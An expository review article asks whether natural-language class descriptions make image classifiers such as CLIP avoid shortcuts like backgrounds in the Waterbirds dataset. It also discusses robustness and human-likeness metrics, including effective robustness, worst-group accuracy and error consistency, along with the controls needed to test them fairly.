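# Do Natural-Language Class Descriptions Make Image Models Generalize More Like Humans?

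## Class descriptions, shortcuts and why one might help with the other

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and the label is usually just a number that stands for the class. A class description is text that says what members of the class look like. For a duck, it might list webbed feet, a broad flat bill and dense plumage. Each of these short phrases is called a descriptor. Researchers have tried several ways of giving descriptions to image models, partly to improve accuracy and partly in the hope that the models will generalize more like people. For example, people can recognize a cow on a beach, but image models often fail to because the cows in their training photographs stood on grass.

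It is hard to tell whether class descriptions help with shortcuts, because adding text to a classifier tends to bring other changes, such as extra training data, extra parameters or averaging over many prompts. Any of these can change the results, regardless of what the words mean.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that reproduces the cow problem under controlled conditions. They started with bird photographs annotated with each bird's species and outline. They grouped seabirds (such as gulls, puffins and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) into the class "waterbird", and all other species into "landbird". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background of either water (an ocean or a natural lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest).

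In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, half of each kind of bird appears on water and half on land, so the background doesn't predict the kind of bird. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images.

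A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right but 50% of the test images, and it would misclassify every waterbird on land. Published averages can hide this. When Sagawa and colleagues report average test accuracy, they weight the four combinations of bird and background by how common each is in training, so this classifier would still average 95%. Its failure is visible only when accuracy is reported separately for each combination.

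### Shortcuts and what a label leaves open

The background in Waterbirds is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the model is later used on. The bill and feet are core features, which belong to the class itself and still predict the label when the setting changes. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

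Many papers call a shortcut a "spurious attribute". *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) defines one as an attribute that correlates with the label in training without being causally related to it, and forms a group for each combination of class and spurious attribute values. Waterbirds has two classes and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. With three two-valued shortcuts instead of one, there would be sixteen groups, and a classifier would have to avoid relying on any of the three.

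*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by where they fail. Some rules do not fit even the training images. Others fit those but fail on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the data change in some systematic way that does not affect the intended rule. The paper's toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The task could be solved by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People use shape, but the network used position and fell to guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around.

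Those training images alone don't reveal which rule the designers intended. The rule a model learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning all the assumptions that its architecture, training data, loss function and training procedure build in. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut, because it processes every part of an image in the same way. They also doubt that larger datasets solve the problem, because many shortcuts reflect real regularities, such as grazing cows mostly standing on grass. Other shortcuts come from how the data were collected. One pneumonia detector had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token visible in the scan, and its predictions relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. People also use context, and react faster to an object in its usual place, but their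 accuracy drops much less than a model's when the context is missing.

Waterbirds is slightly easier to learn correctly than the stars and moons, because about 240 training images contradict the background rule. A large network can still fit the data by using the background for most images and memorizing the exceptions. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, also consider a version with no exceptions, where sorting by bird and sorting by place produce identical labels. Someone who knows that the task is about birds can choose between the two rules at once, but labels of 0 and 1 don't give a learner that information. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, make the same criticism of numerical labels in general, arguing that they identify a class without describing its attributes or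 its relation to other classes, so the model has to work out useful abstractions from pixel statistics alone.

### How CLIP compares an image with text

To use a description, a classifier must be able to compare words with pictures. Much of the research relies for this on CLIP, a vision-language model (trained on images and text together) that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*.

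CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Because both vectors lie in one shared space, their directions are comparable. The measure is cosine similarity. If u is the image's vector and v the text's, then

sim(image, text) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

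Radford and colleagues trained the encoders on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs, raised the similarity of every image to its own text and lowered its similarity to the other texts in the batch. This objective compares whole images with whole texts, so it contains no signal about which part of a picture a word refers to.

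The model can then classify images without further training. The user writes each class as text, for example "A photo of a waterbird.", encodes the texts and the image, and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled training images for the task. The text vectors serve as the weights of a linear classifier, so rewriting the text produces a new classifier with very little computation.

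The text can be just a class name, but some names are ambiguous. Radford and colleagues point out that the ImageNet photo collection has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the construction machine, and that "boxer" in a dataset of pets means a dog, though a text encoder could as easily interpret it as an athlete. "Waterbird" has a different problem, which is that it contains the word "water" and so may move the text vector towards the shortcut.

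Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, replace the name with a class description. They ask a language model which visual features distinguish a class in a photo, score the image against each descriptor, and average the scores. Suppose the photograph shows a gull in a bamboo forest, and CLIP returns these invented similarities:

| Class | Text | Similarity | Class score |
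|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | bare name | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Landbird | bare name | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Waterbird | "webbed feet" | 0.27 | |
| Waterbird | "a hooked bill" | 0.25 | 0.26 (average) |
| Landbird | "toes that grip a branch" | 0.22 | |
| Landbird | "a short, cone-shaped bill" | 0.24 | 0.23 (average) |

With bare class names, the forest background leads CLIP to classify the gull as a landbird, but adding descriptors changes the label to waterbird. Small gaps in similarity matter because CLIP multiplies similarities by a learned factor of up to 100 before turning them into probabilities. At a factor of 100, the 0.02 gap between the bare names gives landbird a probability of 88% and waterbird 12%.

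Menon and Vondrick's method keeps the class name in the text, as in "lion, which has tawny or golden fur", because descriptors are relative. A mouse's long tail, for example, is shorter than an elephant's short one. The choice makes sense, but a high score for such a text may come more from the name than from the descriptor.

A description can also reintroduce a shortcut. Their language model produced "cash register" as a descriptor for both "shoe store" and "barber shop". A description of waterbirds that mentioned lakes would give the classifier the cue it is supposed to stop using.

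### Where a description can enter a classifier

Matching at test time, as in the gull example, is the simplest approach. It changes only the text and keeps the same images, encoders and rule.

Text can also describe the shortcut instead of the class. In CLIP's shared space, subtracting the vector for "a forest" from the vector for "a lake" gives a direction that roughly corresponds to scenery. A developer can remove that direction from every image vector before comparing the images with the classes. With a chat model that accepts images, the developer can instead tell the model to judge the bird and ignore the background.

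A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as "webbed feet" and "hooked bill", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. A person can therefore read the scores behind a decision and correct them if necessary.

The remaining route is extra supervision during training. In one method studied by Gowda and colleagues, a language model encodes a description of each class, and an extra loss term pushes the similarities between image features towards the similarities between descriptions. If the descriptions of gulls and terns are close, the features of gull and tern photographs should end up close too. Petryk and colleagues use CLIP to estimate which region of each training image matches a phrase, which can be as general as "a photo of a bird", and then penalize the classifier for being sensitive to pixels elsewhere. Both methods use text only during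 training, so the finished classifier runs on images alone.

These methods differ in whether text can change the image encoder. Test-time matching and removing a direction from the encoder's output both leave the encoder unchanged, so text can only select among features it already represents. Training with text can change which features the encoder represents, but it also changes much else about the model, which makes the effect of the text harder to isolate.

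### The hope

People often learn visual categories from words. *ZEST* (2020), a paper on recognizing classes from text, gives the example of someone who knows horses but has never seen a zebra. That person can pick out a zebra once told that zebras have hooves, a mane, a tail, pointed ears and black and white stripes.

Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, measured how well this works. One person in each pair learned an invented species by clicking through 50 pictures of creatures, some of which belonged to it, and then explained the species to the other person in a chat window. Both then sorted 50 new pictures. The students, who had seen no labelled examples, were on average only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers, and the explanations took about a minute less than studying the pictures. In later experiments by Arseny Moskvichev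 and co-authors, summarized in the Santa Fe Institute's *Sharing visual categories through language*, people learned equally well from words and from examples when teachers could prepare as much material as they liked. Words were more reliable when material was limited, and combining words with examples worked best.

There is reason to expect the same advantage in machines. Radford and colleagues point out that language can specify a visual concept directly, whereas a learner has to infer it from examples, and a single image contains many concepts that it might be meant to show. Language also picks out parts and attributes of an animal, which stay the same wherever the animal is. A gull has webbed feet in a forest as well as on a lake. The Waterbirds shift would therefore hardly affect a classifier that identified birds by their feet and bills.

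The human evidence is conditional, however, because Chopra and colleagues' participants already knew what wings and thorns look like. Where students fell well behind their teachers, a few teachers had usually not used the simple word, for instance describing a bug without wings as "like a worm". Brooks and Hannah (2006), in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*, go further and argue that everyday feature lists do not define categories at all. A student told them that a bird sings, flies and has feathers. An opera singer in a feather boa on an airplane meets all of those terms, but the student found the example silly because she had meant birdlike singing, birdlike flying and feathers the bird grew itself. In their experiments with invented animals, a feature that looked as it had in training influenced people's choices more than a new-looking feature that fitted the words equally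 well. On this account, people learn where to look from a description, but they learn what the features look like through perceptual learning. An image model would need something comparable for descriptions to help it in the same way.

### The doubt

A description may name the right feature while the image encoder responds to something else. The score shows only that an image's vector lies close to the vector for a text about a tiger with stripes. That closeness could come from the stripes, the word "tiger" or the jungle behind the animal, so it doesn't establish Menon and Vondrick's claim that their method lets one know an image was labelled a tiger because the model saw its stripes. In one of their failure cases, the text "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" retrieved jaguars but favoured stock photos of them, especially photos with the word "stock" printed on the image.

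The worry predates CLIP. *Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014) observes that visual attributes are often harder to learn accurately than the object categories they are supposed to explain. CLIP's design may add to the difficulty. *RA-ClipScore* (2026), a paper on judging generated images, hypothesizes that competition between texts during training amplifies dominant attributes and suppresses those that occur alongside them, and that a single vector for the whole image leaves little room for local detail. Both effects could matter for the gull, whose feet are a small detail in an image filled mostly by bamboo.

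Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* that descriptors written by a language model provide little visual evidence of their own, and that the class name in the prompt accounts for most of the performance. Petryk and colleagues had earlier warned that conditioning a model on language may not be enough to stop it from attending to a shortcut.

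Suppose the four descriptors for the gull in the forest stay the same, but the encoder was trained on the phrase "webbed feet" mostly alongside pictures of birds on water, so its score for the phrase depends on the water. In the bamboo forest, "webbed feet" now gets 0.21 and "a hooked bill" 0.23, an average of 0.22. "Toes that grip a branch" rises to 0.27 because the picture is full of stems and branches, and with 0.23 for the cone-shaped bill, the landbird average is 0.25. The gull is again classified as a landbird, now with a plausible list of anatomical reasons. Pasting the same gull onto a lake would distinguish the two encoders, because the score for "webbed feet" would barely change with the first and would rise with the second.

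## How to measure whether a model generalizes like a person

"Generalizes like a person" can mean that a model stays accurate when the data change, doesn't use shortcuts, or makes mistakes on the same images as people. A model can have one of these properties without the others. A classifier that ignores the background may still fail on blurry photographs, and a very accurate one may make its few errors on images that people find easy. Each property therefore needs its own measure, and anyone who claims that class descriptions help should specify which property improved.

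### Accuracy under distribution shift

Accuracy on images that differ from the training data isn't enough to show how well a model copes with change, because a model that does better on ordinary images usually does better on these shifted ones too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points while the first loses only 5.

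They therefore define effective robustness as accuracy under shift minus the value that ordinary accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β is a baseline fitted to existing models. To obtain β, Taori and colleagues took 78 standard models trained on ImageNet, converted each accuracy p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), and fitted a straight line. The line fitted almost perfectly for ImageNetV2, a later attempt to replicate the ImageNet test set.

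Suppose the line were logit(acc₂) = logit(acc₁) − 0.6, which is invented but realistic. It would predict 69% accuracy under shift for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, and 83% for a model with 90%. The two models in the example would then have effective robustness of about +6 and −7 points. If class descriptions only made a classifier better in general, they would move it along the line and leave ρ at zero.

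A method can raise ρ by damaging ordinary accuracy more than shifted accuracy, so a high ρ is not enough. Taori and colleagues add a second quantity, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a method is applied to a model: τ = acc₂(with the method) − acc₂(without it). On a test using neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, models trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness (ρ) of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. On average, their shifted accuracy was higher than their ordinary accuracy predicted, but lower than that of the models they came from.

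The baseline also has to match the model's training data. ImageNet is ordinary test data for a network trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP, which learned from other photographs. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) therefore plots ImageNetV2 accuracy against accuracy on two ordinary test sets, one for each of the two collections its models were trained on. A vision-language model may sit above a line fitted to ImageNet models partly because of the choice of ordinary test set.

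### Reliance on a shortcut

Effective robustness doesn't identify what a model relies on. If the shortcut is known, a more direct measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all groups g:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of acc(g).

In Waterbirds, g runs over the four combinations of bird type and background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, until it fitted the training images perfectly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of that average, so a fall from 100% to 60% in that group would lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

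Worst-group accuracy is very sensitive to how the comparison model was trained. These are Sagawa and colleagues' results for the same network on the same data, with no text involved:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, until the network fits the training images | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
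| Stopped after one pass, minimizing the loss of the worst group | 93.2% | 86.0% |

A description method that reached 60% would beat the network in the third row by 53 points but only match the one in the first. The last row shows what accuracy is possible without any description of a bird, although that method needs a background label for every training image. Settings also affect the results of other methods. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varied by as much as 7 points either way when two settings of a method for discovering the groups changed.

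Part of the variation is plain sampling error. *ExMap* (2024) lists 2,255 test images for each landbird group and 642 for each waterbird group. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 60% on 642 images is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 642) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 56% to 64%. The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 2.7 points if the two models' errors are independent. Comparing them image by image usually gives a tighter estimate, since both models see the same birds. The validation set is noisier still. It has only about 135 images in each waterbird group, so the standard error is around 4 points, and anyone who picks a prompt or a training setting by its worst-group validation accuracy is partly picking noise.

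Low worst-group accuracy doesn't always come from a shortcut. A classifier with 60% accuracy in all four groups would have the same worst-group accuracy as Sagawa and colleagues' network, but its accuracy wouldn't depend on the background. The gap within a class, meaning accuracy on waterbirds on water minus accuracy on waterbirds on land, is therefore also worth reporting. A description that makes a model rely more on the bird and less on the background should shrink this gap.

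Worst-group accuracy also covers only the groups that someone has defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species inside the smallest Waterbirds group without changing the backgrounds. Most existing methods then lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, evidently because some of what they had learned was specific to the original mix of birds.

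Shape bias is a narrower measure, for one pair of cues. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used images whose shape comes from one class and whose texture comes from another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 classified that image as an Indian elephant, whereas people go by the shape. The score is

shape bias = (shape answers) / (shape answers + texture answers).

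Shape bias ignores every image on which the model chose neither the shape class nor the texture class. If a model sees 1,200 test images and picks the shape class on 96, the texture class on 4, and something irrelevant on the other 1,100, its shape bias is 0.96. That matches the human average, even though the model chose the shape class on only 8% of the images. Shape bias is also a poor measure of how much a model relies on backgrounds. For example, a classifier could recognize a lake by the shape of its shoreline and then label every bird on it a waterbird.

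### Errors on the same images

Two observers with equal accuracy may find quite different images difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to measure this. They record only whether each observer got each image right or wrong, and compare the observed agreement with the agreement that independent observers would reach by chance. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

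expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

This is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. A value of 1 means the two observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images, 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different images.

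Suppose a person and a model each classify 100 images and each get 80 right:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 images, including those both get wrong, so observed agreement is 0.80. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The correction for chance matters a lot here, because if the two had shared no errors, they would still have agreed on 60 of the 100 images, but kappa would have been −0.25.

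When two observers are equally accurate, kappa can be read as the share of outcomes that one would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*). In the example, it is as if the model had copied the person's outcomes on 37.5% of the images.

When the accuracies differ, kappa cannot reach 1. Suppose the model improves to 95 correct and the person stays at 80. Even if all five of the model's errors are among the person's twenty, observed agreement is 0.85, expected agreement is 0.77, and kappa is only 0.35. If the model made no errors, kappa would be 0. A description that made a classifier more accurate than people could therefore lower its error consistency even if its remaining errors were just as humanlike.

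Kappa is also noisy. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the example is about 0.15 to 0.60. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracies near 75% and no higher than 90%. Few papers on class descriptions could meet those conditions with a bird dataset, because they would first need people's answers to every image.

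Even a high kappa wouldn't prove that a model works the way people do, because similar errors are necessary but not sufficient evidence of similar strategies. Geirhos and his co-authors give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that produce identical output by different procedures.

### The model-vs-human benchmark

Most published comparisons use human data from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). Its benchmark, model-vs-human, has 17 experiments. Twelve distort photographs to varying degrees, for example by adding noise or lowering contrast. The other five use sketches, outlines, silhouettes, images in the style of a painting, and images with conflicting shape and texture. In a darkened laboratory, 90 people gave 85,120 answers. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a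 noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain, and the person then chose one of 16 everyday classes, such as dog, chair or airplane. Models classify the same images, and the benchmark averages error consistency over people, distortion strengths and experiments.

Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models. The best ones matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the experiments but still made different errors from people. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people but scored poorly on error consistency. More accurate models made more human-like errors on sketches, outlines, silhouettes, blurred images and images with conflicting cues, but not in the other twelve experiments.

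A strong shape bias also did not guarantee high accuracy. Networks trained to resist misleading images had a stronger shape bias than nearly all the others, but rotating images by 90 degrees still cut their accuracy by 50%.

Klein and colleagues later calculated confidence intervals for these results. The gap between people and models remained, but each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. An improvement of a few hundredths from adding descriptions would therefore be hard to tell from noise on this benchmark. Newer human data show a similar gap. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduces a set of distortions designed for models trained on web-scale data, reports error consistencies between 0.15 and 0.45.

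A more basic limitation is that none of the benchmark's experiments moves an object to an unusual background. They alter style, texture and image quality, so a description that stopped a classifier from relying on the background, as in Waterbirds, might leave every score unchanged. The human scores also come from people's first glance at each image. People with more time would probably do better, and they might use a description differently.

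### How blurring the images raised the score

The clearest warning about human-likeness scores comes from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026), a study that kept the text the same throughout. Imagen, a text-to-image model that researchers had adapted to classify images, had held the highest error consistency on model-vs-human. One explanation was that learning to generate images leads to more human-like vision. The study points out that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels. This acts as a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure, as blurring does.

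Wolff and colleagues tested this on OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP. The model classified the benchmark's images zero-shot, using the 16 class names in 80 standard prompt templates. They then blurred the test images, or shrank them to Imagen's resolution and enlarged them again, without changing the model or its prompts.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
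| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring raised error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37, well above Imagen's. The remaining gap to people was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for Imagen. Blurring also brought shape bias up to the human average. Almost all the other models tested improved as well, including networks trained without any language. Stronger blurring kept raising shape bias, but error consistency peaked and then fell.

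Wolff and colleagues also used an optimizer to find the filter that would best match people's errors. The result was also a low-pass filter, with an error consistency of 0.38. That score is biased upward because they fitted the filter to the benchmark's own images without holding any out for testing, whereas the ordinary blur needed no such fitting.

They think blurring works because it imitates the eye. The eye's optics and the early stages of vision pass on less fine detail than a camera does, especially when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. A filter built from published measurements of human contrast sensitivity gave 0.365, nearly the same as the best blur.

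Part of the gain may come from the model's accuracy moving to the human level. Blurring lowered it from 0.78 to 0.72, exactly the human average, and the maximum possible kappa is highest when accuracies match. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the best error consistency any model could achieve on the benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67, and that this maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Their experiments show that losing fine detail is enough to produce scores like Imagen's, which largely explains its record. But they did not run Imagen without its resizing step, so the generative training could still contribute something.

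A model can score as much more human-like on two standard measures without any change in what it has learned about dogs or chairs. So if a method that uses class descriptions also changes the image resolution, the cropping or the encoder, a higher error consistency doesn't show that the descriptions caused the increase.

### What people do with verbal descriptions

Benchmarks like this one test people only on classes they already know. It would be fairer to compare a model that has just received a class description with a person who has also just received one.

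Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers (2019), in *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words*, modelled this kind of teaching by assuming that words set rough limits on a category and examples refine them. For example, "webbed feet" rules out sparrows, and a few pictures show how much webbing counts. In their experiment, changing the stimuli affected teaching by words less than teaching by examples. The model would also explain why people in the later Moskvichev experiments learned best from words and examples together.

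Teachers of natural categories often describe the diagnostic features and also illustrate them, a technique called feature highlighting. Meagher, McDaniel and Nosofsky, in *Effects of Feature Highlighting and Causal Explanations on Category Learning*, studied it in rock classification, where samples vary along many complex dimensions and the boundaries between types are fuzzy. A list of descriptors for CLIP only describes the features, and relies on the encoder to have already learned what they look like.

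People need that earlier learning too. *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025) gives the example of a warning that mushrooms with red on the cap or stem are poisonous. The warning helps only someone who can already recognize red, caps and stems.

Words seem to help people learn categories even when nobody gives them a description. In *Finding categories through words* (2020), Zettersten and Lupyan asked people to sort circles made of three coloured segments into two categories, by trial and error. One segment's colour predicted the category perfectly, and each of the other two predicted it correctly 75% of the time. This is close to a shortcut problem, where one feature is reliable and others usually work. Half the participants saw colours that were easy to name, such as blue and orange. The other half saw colours that were hard to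 name but about as easy to tell apart.

The researchers used nearly three million answers from an online naming survey to decide which colours were nameable. Their index is the probability that two randomly chosen answers for a colour match. If six people call a colour "red" and four call it "pink", the index is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) = 0.47.

People learned the categories faster and more accurately when the colours had common names. The difference was about one standard deviation (d = 1.01), and six further experiments with colours and shapes found the same effect, with sizes from 0.46 to 1.12. The smallest effect came from the strictest control, in which both groups saw the same shapes, rotated to make them easier or harder to name. Zettersten and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in adults (d = 1.06) and a weaker one in children (d = 0.57). Children who knew more of the difficult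 colour words did better with the hard-to-name colours.

Zettersten and Lupyan propose that names help people learn categories by making hypotheses easier to form and test. "It's about redness" is easier to keep in mind than a rule about a pinkish purple. If image models used descriptions as people do, descriptors built from common words with widely agreed meanings should help them more than equally accurate but awkward ones. Testing this prediction would be a more specific test of human-likeness than measuring overall accuracy. But the experiments don't establish that naming protects people from shortcuts, because they measured how well people learned the categories, not what happened when the 75% cues later reversed.

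### Language and human-like biases in artificial agents

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, came closer to directly testing whether descriptions make a machine learn like a person. In their game, agents had to uncover all the red tiles on a 4 × 4 grid of hidden tiles while uncovering as few white ones as possible. The red tiles formed a pattern, so an agent that had learned which patterns were likely could guess where the next red tile was.

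Kumar and colleagues needed patterns that reflect human expectations. They showed people a grid with one tile covered and asked which colour would make the grid follow a very simple rule. Each answer went into the grid that the next person saw. After many rounds, the grids contained the lines, blocks and symmetries that people find natural. For comparison, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict covered tiles in these grids, and used it to generate a second set of grids with similar statistics, in which no person chose the tiles.

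People did better on the human-made grids, while an agent trained only to play the game did better on the machine-made ones. The agent had trained entirely on human-made grids, but it learned a useful way to play that differs from the one people use.

Kumar and colleagues then also trained the agents to predict a vector representing a description of the grid. Some agents trained with descriptions written by people, and others with synthetic sentences listing the row and column of every red tile. The human descriptions made the agents more human-like than the synthetic ones did. Performance improved on the human-made grids and got worse on the machine-made ones, as would be expected if the agents had acquired a human bias and not just more skill.

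The synthetic sentences are a good control because they specify the grid completely, so the agents with human descriptions didn't benefit from extra facts about it. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to abstraction, since people compress a pattern into a phrase while the synthetic text lists coordinates. Short computer programs that draw the grids had a similar effect when they included reusable subroutines, and a weaker one when they didn't. Natural language may therefore be one convenient source of abstraction among several. The synthetic sentences were also longer and more repetitive, and the language model that turned the texts into vectors may have represented them less well, which could also explain some of the difference.

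This is good evidence that the content of a description can shift what a network learns towards human expectations, but it is weak evidence about photographs. The agents saw grids of 16 tiles, each red or white, so they didn't have to pick out details from a complex scene, such as webbed feet in a picture of a bamboo forest. Each description also covered a single grid, whereas a class description has to fit every member of a class. And the grids had no feature like the background in Waterbirds, which predicts the right answer in training but fails afterwards.

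### Controls for a fair test

Kumar and colleagues could credit the content of the descriptions because they compared them with other text used in the same way. Image classifiers need the same treatment. Four runs cover the main alternative explanations for a gain:

- Run the method with random text. This can mean random words, one set of phrases shared by all classes, or the real descriptions shuffled so that gulls get the text for woodpeckers. The number of texts should stay the same, and if the original prompts include the class name, these should too. Any gain that remains comes from something other than the meaning of the descriptors, such as averaging over many prompts.
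- Run it with the class name only, using as many prompt templates as the descriptions have descriptors. Otherwise a method with twenty texts per class competes with a baseline that has one.
- Train on the same images without the text. The same number of images isn't enough. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that changing only the size of a training set, with its distribution held constant, doesn't affect effective robustness. A change in which images the set contains can affect it, and a captioned dataset usually contains different images from a labelled one.
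- Keep the extra parameters and take away the text. If a method adds a layer that compares images with description vectors, for example, the control replaces those vectors with random or freely learned ones of the same length.

A method that only rewrites prompts for a trained model needs only the random-text and name-only control runs, because its images and parameters don't change. A method that trains an encoder with descriptions needs all four control runs. Researchers should draw the random text several times, since a single draw can shift worst-group accuracy by more than the 2-point standard error on 642 images. They should use the same image resolution and preprocessing in every run, because blurring images can change error consistency. They should also tune the controls as carefully as their own method.

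## What language in pretraining contributes to robustness

Using class descriptions requires a pretrained model, usually CLIP or one of its successors. CLIP loses about 6 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose about 12. A common argument for CLIP is that learning from language made it robust, but it also learned from far more varied images, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the text from that of the images. Studies that train on the same images with and without text can. These studies mostly use captions of single photographs, which may contain little information about what a class looks like, so their results are more useful for choosing a model than for judging the value of class descriptions.

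### Captions and labels on the same images

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, by Alex Fang and co-authors, considers five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution of images in it, language during training, language in the prompts at test time, and CLIP's training objective, a contrastive loss. Earlier experiments with random subsets had ruled out size.

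The researchers built a dataset called ImageNet-Captions to isolate the effect of language during training. They could retrieve the original title, description and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images because many of the photographs came from the website Flickr. This text names the image's class in 94% of cases but often describes the image poorly. One photograph of a drake is titled "Reflected Duck" and has tags that include "lake", "water" and "bird".

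They then trained the same image encoder on these photographs in two ways, with the captions and CLIP's loss or with ordinary class labels. Training with labels gave much higher accuracy on ImageNet (48.7% against 31.5%), so a fair comparison needs models of similar ordinary accuracy. The researchers also trained on subsets of the images, and two of those models match closely:

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Art and other renditions | Sketches | ObjectNet |
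|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, 60% of the images | 23.0% | 17.6% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Labels, 20% of the images | 22.8% | 18.4% | 8.3% | 2.2% | 4.4% |

Training on labels gives slightly better results on three of the shifted tests. Captions lead by 2.2 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects against random backgrounds and from unusual angles, and is the test closest to the background problem in Waterbirds. That lead may be a real effect of the captions, since it also appears at other training set sizes, but it is small. Fang and colleagues found that both kinds of model follow roughly the same trend, and that neither comes close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

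When the researchers started from OpenAI's trained text encoder and kept it fixed, ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve. Replacing every caption with a template such as "A photo of a drake" raised ImageNet accuracy to 50.5%, which suggests that the extra words in the captions made the classes harder to learn.

Prompts at test time didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Fang and colleagues ran over a hundred experiments on a trained CLIP model, varying the class names and the number and wording of the templates, some of which were random words. A few prompts increased effective robustness, but only by lowering ordinary accuracy. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Several image-only methods trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses showed little or no effective robustness.

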